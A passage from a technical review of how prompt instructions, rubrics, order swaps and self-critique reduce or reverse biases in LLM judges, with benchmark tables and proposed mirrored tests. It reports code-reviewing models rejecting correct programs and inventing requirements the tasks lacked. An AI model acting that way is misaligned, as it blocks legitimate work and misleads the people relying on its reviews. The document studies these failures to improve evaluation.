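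| Counter-rule | "Fake citations, unverifiable references, and academic jargon do NOT make an answer more correct." A casual or unsure answer must not lose credit for its tone or its lack of sources. | "Do NOT penalize an answer for being short or concise." Extra steps and extra words earn no credit. |

These counter-rules protect plain and short answers, but neither forbids the judge from penalising a correct answer for being long or citing sources. The benchmark is unlikely to reveal that mistake because the cue is meant to favour the wrong answer.

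#### Results by bias

The table shows each judge's result with the standard prompt, then with the specific instruction. The figures are accuracies, except for position bias, where they are the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Bias | Source of questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | TruthfulQA | .788 → .906 | .712 → .828 | .510 → .748 |
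| Confidence | TruthfulQA | .990 → .990 | .924 → .960 | .928 → .964 |
| Bandwagon | Chatbot Arena | .954 → .968 | .884 → .890 | .902 → .958 |
| Sentiment | ScienceQA | .864 → .908 | .862 → .860 | .789 → .812 |
| Position | Chatbot Arena | .874 → .856 | .800 → .839 | .837 → .864 |
| Verbosity | GSM8K | .940 → .952 | .950 → .944 | .764 → .754 |
| Formatting | MR-GSM8K | .976 → .968 | .952 → .946 | .912 → .908 |

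Scores rose in 13 of the 21 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. Yin and colleagues describe these results in their abstract as "consistent improvements", which is accurate for authority bias, where every judge gained at least 11 points. The average gain across all 21 comparisons is 3.4 points, but two-thirds of the total gain comes from authority bias. The average for the other six biases is 1.3 points.

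Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. A rough check is to treat the two prompts' results as independent samples of 500 and ask which differences exceed two standard errors. Seven rises do:

- authority bias on all three judges
- confidence bias on gpt-oss-120b and Gemma
- bandwagon bias on Gemma
- sentiment bias on Claude

None of the falls does. After the Holm–Bonferroni correction for 21 comparisons, only the three authority results and Gemma's bandwagon result remain significant.

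A paired test would be more sensitive, since both prompts ran on the same samples, but it requires the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Yin and colleagues report enough to calculate this for Claude on authority bias. The standard prompt produced 106 wrong verdicts, and the specific instruction corrected 62 of them. The number of correct verdicts rose by only 59, so the instruction must have made three correct verdicts wrong. These counts give a McNemar's χ² of about 52, far above the threshold of 3.84.

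Most of the falls are too small to be significant even in a paired test. If every changed verdict went the same way, a net loss of five would give a χ² of only 3.2. The formatting losses were four, three and two verdicts, the verbosity losses were three and five, and the sentiment loss on gpt-oss-120b was one. Only Claude's loss of about nine consistent pairs on position bias could be significant in a paired test. So there is no good evidence that the formatting and verbosity instructions either harmed or helped.

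#### Why authority bias responded most

A lack of errors to correct explains part of the pattern. Claude made only 12 errors on the formatting set and five on the confidence set, so no instruction could have improved its accuracy much. But Gemma started with an accuracy of .764 on verbosity bias, with more than 100 errors to correct, and the instruction didn't help. A self-critique pass raised its accuracy to .916, so Gemma could correct at least some of those errors.

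The tasks may explain the difference, since a warning helps only if the judge can settle the question without the cue. TruthfulQA questions cover common misconceptions, and a capable judge often already knows the truth. In a GSM8K pair, the judge has to check a calculation, and ignoring length doesn't help it determine which number is right. Yin and colleagues similarly say that a fixed warning is insufficient for biases that depend on content, in which they include verbosity and formatting.

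Elsewhere in the same discussion, though, they recommend specific instructions for risks that a developer can foresee from the task's format, such as position bias in pairwise comparisons and verbosity bias when the answers differ in length. Their own results give little support to either recommendation. For position bias, consistency rose by 3.9 points on gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 on Gemma but fell by 1.8 on Claude, all within two standard errors. The verbosity results were flat.

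The position instruction also addresses bias in only one direction. It defines position bias as favouring output (a), the one shown first, and tells a judge that leans towards (a) to reconsider whether (b) might be better. This could strengthen the bias of a judge that favours the second answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in *BayesJudge*. Yin and colleagues don't report which way Claude Opus 4.6 leaned, so the cause of its lower consistency is unknown. A safer wording would tell the judge to reconsider a preference for either position.

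#### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Because each instruction combines several forms, the results can't show which part of the authority passage produced its effect. It may have been the definition, the counter-rule about fake citations, or the order to ignore references. A developer could find out by testing each form separately on the same pairs. If "judge only the factual claims" worked as well alone, naming the bias would be unnecessary, and the same line might help against cues nobody had thought to name.

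The instructions for position and bandwagon bias seem to change the judging criterion as well as add a warning. Under the standard pairwise prompt, the judge must choose the factually correct answer. Under these two instructions, it must first assess whether an answer carries out the user's request, in the words of the first LLMBar rule, and then assess helpfulness, accuracy and detail. These criteria suit Chatbot Arena's open-ended questions better than factual correctness does, so some of Gemma's 5.6-point gain on bandwagon bias could come from them rather than from the warning.

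The instructions also match the test pairs unusually well. The authority passage warns about invented citations and tells the judge not to mark down an answer that sounds casual or unsure, which are the two changes Llama made when it built the pairs. In ordinary use, the developer may know that a judge trusts citations but not what the next misleading one will look like. Real answers can also be long, confident and well formatted at the same time, but Yin and colleagues tested each instruction only against its own bias, so their results don't show how a single prompt with seven warnings would perform. They also caution that their new sets use factual questions with clear answers, so the findings may not carry over to creative writing or open-ended dialogue.

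### How much detail in the criterion matters

Other researchers have varied how fully a prompt explains what to judge, without mentioning bias. Their results help estimate what the restated criterion contributes. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared judges from 2023 and 2024 with human ratings on eight datasets and 34 criteria. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another named the criterion, such as "logicality" for a short story. The longest gave a full rubric that defined the criterion and described each score. The table shows the average correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings.

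| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full scored rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | .414 | .468 | .469 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .269 | .310 | .313 |
| Llama 3 70B | .299 | .349 | .367 |
| Phi-3-Medium | .324 | .367 | .334 |
| Llama 3 8B | .256 | .294 | .352 |
| Mistral | .261 | .259 | .311 |

For GPT-4-Turbo, one word naming the criterion accounted for nearly all the gain, and the definitions added .001. The smallest Llama model and Mistral benefited from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it than with the name alone. The benefit of detail also varied by task. Replacing the name with the full rubric raised the average correlation from .262 to .318 and from .273 to .340 on two sets of short stories, which had unusual criteria such as surprise. On a set of news summaries rated for familiar qualities such as fluency, the correlation rose only from .369 to .376.

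These findings suggest that a strong judge mostly needs to be told what to judge, and that a long explanation helps mainly when the criterion is unfamiliar. It is unclear whether the same holds for warnings. Yin and colleagues' passage on authority bias is much longer than "Beware of authority bias", and they didn't test the short version.

Murugadoss and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that judges simply follow their instructions. They scored texts without a prompt, using each model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of .51 with human ratings, compared with .44 for prompted scores. Judges may partly reward text that resembles their training data, in addition to applying the prompt's instructions.

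Soumik tested a more elaborate restatement on five judges from 2024 and 2025. He had each judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 before giving a verdict. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the judges' agreement with people changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant. On 200 LLMBar pairs, Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5%. The correct answer in LLMBar is often short and plain, so a rubric that rewards completeness and depth may have favored the longer wrong answer. A restated criterion can introduce a bias if it lists qualities the task doesn't call for.

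### Formatting between equally good answers

The formatting results from Yin and colleagues don't show whether an instruction can reduce style bias in ordinary comparisons, because one solution in each of their pairs reaches the wrong number. All three judges chose the right solution more than 90% of the time under the standard prompt. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred markdown when the content was the same, and a judge can have that preference and still reject wrong answers. He recommends removing formatting differences before judging or telling the judge to disregard them, but his main comparison doesn't include such an instruction.

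Such an instruction would need to state how much formatting should count, because equally good answers don't give the judge a final number to check, as a maths problem does. One possible wording is "Give no credit for headings, bold text or bullet points in themselves. If the two answers say the same thing, declare a tie." The second sentence directs the judge to compare content and lets it declare a tie when it finds no difference. Soumik's 50 style pairs and their mirrored copies could test this wording directly.

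Self-preference is harder to put into an instruction, because a judge told not to favour its own answers would first have to guess which ones it wrote. Yin and colleagues did not include it among their seven biases. Ye and colleagues found that most of their judges overrated their own answers even when nothing in the prompt identified the author. GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers an average score of 6.98, while the other judges gave them 6.38. Ye and colleagues recommend judging answers with a different model from the one that wrote them.

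## Checking that an instruction has not reversed the bias

A judge that overcorrects after a warning about citations can still pass common bias tests. In the benchmarks that Yin and colleagues built for authority, confidence and formatting bias, the misleading cue always appears on the wrong answer and never on the right one. A program that ignored the question and always picked the answer without citations would score 100% on the authority set. So Gemma 4's large gain on that set after the specific instruction may come from checking claims more carefully, or only from avoiding citations.

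Yin and colleagues rule out overcorrection only for their self-critique pass, because it changed no correct verdict to a wrong one. But they checked this on the same one-sided pairs, where a judge biased against citations would still choose the right answer.

### A mirrored test

Adding a second version of each pair, with the cue on the right answer, can show whether the instruction has reversed the bias. For the question about charging a phone past 100%, the right answer would cite "Sokolov et al." for the finding that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong answer would say without a source that phones die. The wrong answer also needs the casual or hesitant tone that the right answer had in the original pair. A third version with no cue in either answer provides a baseline.

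The figures below are invented to show how the test works.

| Pairs | Accuracy before the instruction | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Cue on the wrong answer | 79% | 91% |
| Cue on the right answer | 97% | 85% |
| Mean | 88% | 88% |

A developer who ran only the first kind of pair would report a gain of 12 points. The mirrored pairs show an equal loss. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The same subtraction works for any cue:

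cue bias = accuracy with the cue on the right answer − accuracy with the cue on the wrong answer

In the invented example, the bias goes from 97 − 79 = +18 points to 85 − 91 = −6 points, so it has reversed and shrunk to a third of its former size. With 500 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval around −6 is about ±4 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. With 100 of each, the interval is about ±9 points, which is too wide to rule out chance.

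Only part of the drop from 97% to 85% is harmful. Suppose the judge scores 88% when neither answer carries the cue. Its original bias then raised accuracy to 97% on the mirrored pairs and lowered it to 79% on the others, whereas a neutral judge would score 88% on both. Successful debiasing should therefore lower accuracy on the mirrored pairs somewhat. Overcorrection begins when that accuracy falls below the no-cue baseline, and here it is three points below.

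The instruction's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the cue accompanies the right answer in real use. If citations appear on the correct answer in 70% of pairs and on the wrong one in 30%, the instruction lowers the invented judge's accuracy from 91.6% to 86.8%. It raises accuracy only if citations mislead more than half the time. The mix also mattered in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, where the judges favoured the more informative answer to a question about an image. They scored above 65% when informativeness was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in 50%.

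Few published tests fully check for bias in both directions. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct long reasoning with incorrect short reasoning, and the reverse. But it also includes a set of hard cases in which the short answer is always correct, so a judge biased against long answers would do well on those. Scores for each direction need to be reported separately.

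Correcting for length bias can reverse it in reward models, which are trained to score answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose training data had been curated to remove a preference for long answers, and found that they could score concise wrong answers above correct ones. This is only weak evidence of how often a prompt would cause a reversal, because a prompt does not change the model's weights.

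### Warnings that produce ties

An instruction can also remove a bias without reversing it and still make the judge less useful. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested five prompts that were increasingly strict about citations. They first used 200 pairs of answers with the same content, where only one answer in each pair displayed sources. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Under a strict prompt, all three declared a tie every time, so on this test the prompt appears to remove the bias completely without reversing it.

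The drawback appeared in another 100 pairs, where one answer was better. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the cited one left out a step in the supporting evidence. For example, both answers said that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain one gave the fact linking the Black Seminoles to the group that lives there. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred it. Almost all the remaining verdicts were ties.

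| Instruction, paraphrased | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97% |
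| Judge correctness first; fuller support may break a tie | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 90% | 43% |
| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 25.5% | 52% |

The collapse in the last row is mostly due to the prompt, which tells the judge to disregard differences in supporting detail. Zhao and colleagues treat that prompt as a stress test. The fourth row is more worrying because its prompt explicitly allows the judge to choose between two correct answers based on which has fuller support, yet Claude still declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%.

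The mildest warning may be enough. On 100 further pairs where people saw little or no difference in quality, GPT-5.5 preferred the slightly weaker cited answer 50.5% of the time under the plain prompt, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. The one-line warning in the second row reduced all three rates to zero and lowered the models' scores by at most three points on the pairs with a real quality gap. Stricter wording could not reduce the rates further, and it lowered the scores on those pairs more.

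These quality-gap pairs are one-sided too, since the cited answer is always the weaker one. Zhao and colleagues did put the citations on the right answer in some of their 150 pairs of right and wrong answers, and they report that accuracy mostly stayed high under stricter prompts. However, the rates they print, all 93% or above, come from pairs with the citations on the wrong answer and from a method that removes citations in a separate call before judging. Choosing between a right and a wrong answer is also easier than choosing between two right answers with unequal support.

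Yin and colleagues' test could not have revealed this kind of loss. Their prompts forbid ties, so a judge that could no longer detect a difference would have had to guess. Every pair also contained a wrong answer. A developer whose prompt allows ties should include pairs with moderate quality gaps and count the ties on those pairs separately, because a tie is correct only when the answers are equally good.

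### Separating the warning from the criterion

A specific instruction can improve verdicts by suppressing a bias or by making it clearer what the judge should assess. In their verbosity instruction, Yin and colleagues warn the judge about length and also restrict it to assessing the final answer, so a rise in accuracy could have come from either part.

Zhao and colleagues' check on wording suggests that the judging criterion can matter a great deal. They rewrote two of their prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran them on 50 pairs of financial answers, in both orders. With faithful rewordings of the third prompt in the table, Claude picked the better answer 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the original. With a rewording of the fourth, it did so 91% of the time, compared with 94% for the original. A variant that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced a tie in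 every comparison. All these prompts discouraged attention to citations, but the outcome depended on whether they let Claude consider the quality of the reasoning.

A control experiment for verbosity bias would run five prompts on the same maths pairs:

| Prompt | Text added to the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Standard | None |
| Criterion only | "Judge only whether the final number is correct." |
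| Warning only | "Beware of verbosity bias, the habit of preferring an answer because it is longer. Do not reward extra length or penalise brevity." |
| Both | The criterion and the warning |
| Placebo | A warning of similar length about a bias the pairs can't trigger, such as a preference for cheerful wording |

Comparing the criterion-only prompt with the full instruction shows whether the warning adds anything. If the placebo also raises accuracy, the benefit probably comes from general caution or the longer prompt.

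The pairs should include some in which the longer answer is right, some in which the shorter one is right, and some in which both are the same length. A warning about length has nothing to correct in the equal-length pairs, so a gain in accuracy there suggests that the instruction made the criterion clearer. A warning that works as intended should narrow the accuracy gap between the other two kinds of pair. If it raises accuracy when the shorter answer is right but lowers it below the baseline when the longer one is right, the judge has overcorrected.

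### Side effects of other prompt changes

The position instruction that Yin and colleagues tested lowered Claude Opus 4.6's consistency from .874 to .856, a change small enough to be noise. Consistency also doesn't measure which slot the judge favours, so it can't show whether the bias has reversed. Claude could have favoured the first slot in every inconsistent pair before the instruction and the second slot in every one after it, and its consistency would still have been .874 and .856. A developer using such an instruction should count how often each slot wins among the inconsistent pairs.

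A prompt change can also shift a bias it never mentions. When Soumik asked judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's verbosity score moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. With only 50 pairs, Claude's shift could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's is less likely to be. The judge's original bias also matters. When Zhao and colleagues padded one of two equivalent answers with empty text, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash all preferred the unpadded answer in at least 92% of comparisons. Preferring answers without padding is reasonable, but a warning against verbosity would target a preference for length that these judges didn't show.

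#### Code judges that reject correct code

The largest shift towards severity was in code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. Using both correct and buggy programs measures wrongful rejections as well as missed bugs, so a judge can't score well on both by rejecting everything.

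The results below are for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each cell gives the rates for the verdict-only prompt, the prompt with an explanation, and the full prompt.

| Judge | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
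| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |

For GPT-4o, the full prompt prevented four false acceptances but caused 77 extra false rejections. On the larger MBPP benchmark, its rejection rate for correct code rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. But asking Mistral for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, and in 14.1% it invented a requirement that the task didn't contain.

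The prompts required the verdict before the explanation, so the written explanation can't have caused the change, and the request for one must have shifted the verdict. One plausible reason is that the full prompt requires further work only after a "no", which may suggest that there is a fault to find.

GPT-4o, which overcorrected most among the commercial models, dates from 2024. None of these prompts warned against a bias, so the result applies to debiasing instructions only by analogy. The two are similar because a passage about fake citations and misleading jargon also encourages the judge to look for faults. In pairwise comparison, extra severity may affect both answers equally and leave the winner unchanged. Extra severity is a greater risk in direct scoring and checklist judging, where each answer has to pass on its own.

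#### General rules that help one task and hurt another

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested prompt changes on ordinary applications instead of judges. It ran Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 30 cases each of data extraction, answering from supplied documents, and following format instructions, and checked the output with simple programs. Adding generic rules to the user's prompt raised Qwen's passes on extraction from 4 to 22, but cut its passes on the document task, which required citations, from 26 to 9. Llama's passes on the document task rose from 19 to 22.

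Guidance written to avoid conflict with the task still left Qwen at 21 on the document task and Llama at 16. Llama's changes are too small to mean much with 30 cases, but Qwen's fall to 9 is well outside the margin of error. The models are small, the cases come partly from templates, and Commey wrote the prompts and the tests himself, so his results don't predict what a warning will do to a current judge. But they show that a harmless-sounding addition can have opposite effects on two tasks, so a developer whose judge grades both maths and essays should test an instruction on both.

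### How many wordings a fair test needs

A difference between two prompts may come from their particular wording instead of their content. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much rewording alone changes a judge's verdicts. Their benchmark has 880 items, and 25 judges assessed each item under two instructions meant to ask the same thing, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". The judges also received each instruction twice without changes. The measure is

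ΔJSS = agreement between two wordings − agreement between repeats of one wording

where JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. A value of −0.05 means that rewording costs five percentage points of agreement beyond the judge's own random variation.

| Task | Verdict | Average ΔJSS | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | −0.180 |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | −0.057 | −0.030 |
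| Preferred response | A or B | −0.045 | Too few results |
| More relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 | −0.036 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, only the losses in coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, because the loss shrank to −0.074 when they reduced the ratings to high or low.

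A judge that is unstable on identical prompts can look insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already low before the wording changes. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was run through an agent program instead of called directly, its agreement between wordings on coherence fell from .792 to .560, but its agreement with itself fell further, from .998 to .684. The difference between the two, ΔJSS, therefore improved from −0.206 to −0.124, although the verdicts had become less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside results with self-agreement below .90 for this reason.

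Their instructions are neutral requests, the roster has no OpenAI models, and no independent reviewer confirmed that the paired wordings mean the same thing. ΔJSS also measures changed verdicts, not lost accuracy, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Still, it helps in judging how large a gain from one wording must be to suggest real debiasing. On the preference task, a loss of 0.045 would mean about 22 extra changed verdicts in a set of 500. If all of them went the right way, accuracy would rise by 4.5 points without any debiasing. Yin and colleagues tested one wording per bias. Their gains of at least 11 points on authority bias are well above this level, but their average gain of 1.3 points on the other six biases is below it.

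JudgeSense doesn't prescribe a number of paraphrases, but a developer can estimate one. If accuracy varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of s points, and the test uses k wordings of the old prompt and k of the new one, the margin of error from wording is roughly

2 × s × √(2/k)

With an assumed s of 2 points, the margin is 5.7 points with one wording of each prompt, 2.5 with five, and 1.8 with ten. Sampling error from the limited number of pairs adds to these margins. One wording of each prompt can therefore establish a gain of 11 points, but a gain of 3 points needs about five wordings of each, or more if s is larger. The paraphrases must keep the same criterion, including what may break a tie. The developer should write them before seeing any results and average over all of them.

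## Adding reasoning, a second pass or an order swap

When an instruction only partly removes a bias, a developer can use more computation on each verdict. The table shows how much computation each of the main additions requires for one pairwise comparison.

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Plain verdict, with or without a debiasing instruction | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 1, with a longer reply |
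| Scored rubric filled in before the verdict | 1, with a longer reply |
| Order swap | 2 |
| Reasoning, scored rubric and order swap together | 2, with longer replies |
| Self-critique pass | 3 |
| External critic | 2 if the critic finds no bias, otherwise 3 or more |

A longer reply can add far fewer tokens than a second call. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring, and the average call grew from 515 tokens to 606. Their basic prompt already asked for a short rationale, so the increase would be larger for a judge that normally replies with one letter.

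### Reasoning and scored rubrics in one call

Soumik tested nine strategies on five judges from 2024 and 2025. None is a specific debiasing instruction, so his results can't show whether an extra call reduces bias more than a good warning does.

The next two tables cover the five strategies he reports in full. "Combined" means one prompt with reasoning and a five-criterion rubric, run in both orders. The first table gives agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs.

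| Judge | Plain | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .660 | .667 | .660 | .662 | .655 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .580 | .588 | .600 | .652 | .695 |
| GPT-4o | .650 | .665 | .640 | .654 | .657 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | .650 | .680 | .672 | .660 | .695 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .635 | .682 | .655 | .655 | .710 |

The second gives accuracy on 200 LLMBar pairs, where one answer is clearly better but the other often looks more impressive.

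| Judge | Plain | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .835 | .760 | .840 | .835 | .765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .740 | .700 | .740 | .870 | .780 |
| GPT-4o | .734 | .623 | .719 | .764 | .653 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | .665 | .600 | .585 | .705 | .535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .800 | .785 | .820 | .830 | .810 |

The rubric had little effect by itself, perhaps because the judge's verdict didn't have to match its rubric scores. The judge scored both answers on five criteria and then gave its verdict in a separate field.

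Step-by-step reasoning never lowered a judge's result on either benchmark. Claude gained 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar, while the other four judges gained between 0 and 4. The plain prompt also asked for some reasoning, so the comparison shows the effect of requiring a full analysis before the verdict.

Claude's gain may come more from declaring fewer ties than from being less biased. Under the plain prompt it declared 98 ties on MT-Bench, and people declared 97, yet it agreed with people less than any other judge did, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. With step-by-step reasoning it declared only 14. Picking winners more often would also help on LLMBar, where no pair is a tie.

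Reasoning reduced style bias in two of the worst cases, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. It didn't reduce verbosity bias in any of the five judges. Gemini Pro stayed at +0.40, Llama rose from +0.44 to +0.46 and Gemini Flash rose from +0.24 to +0.32, while the two judges with no clear preference for length moved towards longer answers. This may be because a judge that writes out the merits of each answer finds more to list in the longer one.

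### Swapping the order

An order swap slightly raised agreement for every judge on MT-Bench but lowered accuracy for every judge on LLMBar. The losses in the LLMBar table range from 1.5 to 11.1 points, although the paper's text gives 3 to 13. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from how they treat ties.

On MT-Bench, people declared a tie in 97 of the 400 pairs, so a judge that always picks a winner can't agree with them more than 75.8% of the time. Four of the five judges almost never declared ties under the plain prompt. The order swap turned order-dependent verdicts into ties, and some of these matched ties that people had declared. Gemini Flash went from 17 ties to 51, and its agreement with people rose by 4.7 points.

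On LLMBar, a tie always counts as an error. If the judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped, the result is a tie, so a verdict that was correct in the first order becomes an error and one that was wrong remains an error. Apart from random variation between runs, the swap could therefore only lower accuracy. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points means that for roughly one pair in nine, its verdict was correct in the first order but changed after the swap. This shows that those verdicts were unreliable, not that the swap made GPT-4o a worse judge, but the scoring gives no credit for detecting unreliable verdicts.

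A developer who needs a winner for every pair needs another way to resolve the disagreements. Commey suggests sending them to a person. That is practical if 5% of verdicts reverse, but much less so for the closely matched summaries that Zarei and colleagues studied, where 24% to 53% reversed.

An order swap also leaves most other biases in place. A judge that favors longer or better-formatted answers, or answers with invented citations, will favor the same answer in either order. In Soumik's tests, the swap alone changed style bias by at most 0.06.

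#### The combined prompt

The combined prompt produced the largest gains on MT-Bench. For Claude Sonnet 4, it corrected 69 verdicts and made 23 others wrong, a net gain of 11.5 points. Gemini Flash gained 7.5 points and Llama gained 4.5, but GPT-4o and Gemini Pro barely changed. The separate results suggest that the source of the gains differs by model. Claude gained 7.2 points from reasoning alone and 0.8 from the swap alone, whereas Flash and Llama gained more from the swap than from reasoning.

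Reasoning also left Claude with fewer forced ties after the order swap. Swapping produced ties on 33% of pairs with the plain prompt but only 12.5% with the combined prompt, apparently because the combined prompt made Claude's verdicts depend less on order.

Soumik concludes that a mid-tier judge with the right strategy can outperform a frontier one, because Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation and Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. That difference is six pairs out of 400, so it is fairer to say that Flash matched Claude at about a fifteenth of the price. The prices and models date from 2025.

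The combined prompt improved agreement with people on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar it was worse than reasoning alone for all five judges, and Llama fell to .535. On the constructed pairs, it also raised verbosity bias, the preference for padded answers, in four of the five judges, to +0.56 for Llama.

#### Allowing ties and asking for analysis

A tie option seems to go well with an order swap, since it lets the judge say that two answers are equally good. Zarei and colleagues tested it together with a written analysis of each criterion before the verdict. Four judges compared summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The table shows how often swapping the summaries changed the verdict when the article came after them. Changes between a tie and a winner are included. The second column is for an ordinary prompt that asks for an overall winner,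 and the next four are for the separate criteria.

| Judge | Overall winner, no ties | Neither addition | Tie option | Written analysis | Both | Same winner in both orders, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7% | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
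| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7% | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

Either addition alone could increase disagreement. Under the overall prompt, offering a tie raised disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came first, DeepSeek chose a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreement still rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because the extra option changed its choices between the two summaries.

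Using both additions reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations, compared with using neither. That baseline is poor, though, because asking about each criterion separately had usually increased disagreement. Compared with the ordinary overall prompt, the full method did better in seven combinations and worse in one, where GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0% when the article came first.

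Most of the new consistent verdicts are ties. With both additions, the judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Median disagreement was 4.0% for fluency, where ties were common, but 42.7% for informativeness, where the judge had to decide which facts mattered. The study has no human labels, so it is unknown whether people would also have called those pairs equal. Many ties may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but a method that finds a stable winner in one comparison out of ten is of little use for choosing between two answers.

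### The self-critique pass

Yin and colleagues had each judge review its own verdict in three steps:

1. The judge picks an answer under the standard prompt, which forbids an explanation.
2. A critique prompt shows the judge the question, the answers and the verdict, and describes one bias. The judge reasons step by step about whether the bias affected the verdict and ends with "Yes" or "No".
3. A third prompt shows the first verdict and the critique, and the judge decides again. The prompt tells it to treat the critique as a reference and use its own judgment.

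The table gives the results before and after on the same seven test sets used for the specific instructions. The figures are accuracies, except for position bias, where they measure consistency when the order is swapped.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | .788 → .844 | .712 → .824 | .510 → .656 |
| Confidence | .990 → .994 | .924 → .962 | .928 → .962 |
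| Bandwagon | .954 → .974 | .884 → .928 | .902 → .962 |
| Sentiment | .864 → .898 | .862 → .894 | .789 → .825 |
| Position | .874 → .918 | .800 → .782 | .837 → .878 |
| Verbosity | .940 → .986 | .950 → .958 | .764 → .916 |
| Formatting | .976 → .984 | .952 → .972 | .912 → .956 |

Results improved in 20 of the 21 cases. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where the drop is small enough to be noise. Eleven of the gains exceed two standard errors on the rough check for independent samples, compared with seven for the specific instructions. Excluding authority bias, the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 for the instructions.

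#### Why the critique missed invented authority

Authority bias is the exception, since the specific instruction did better than the critique on all three judges, by only 0.4 points for gpt-oss-120b but by 6.2 for Claude and 9.2 for Gemma. The critique corrected 28 of the 106 errors Claude made under the standard prompt, and the instruction corrected 62.

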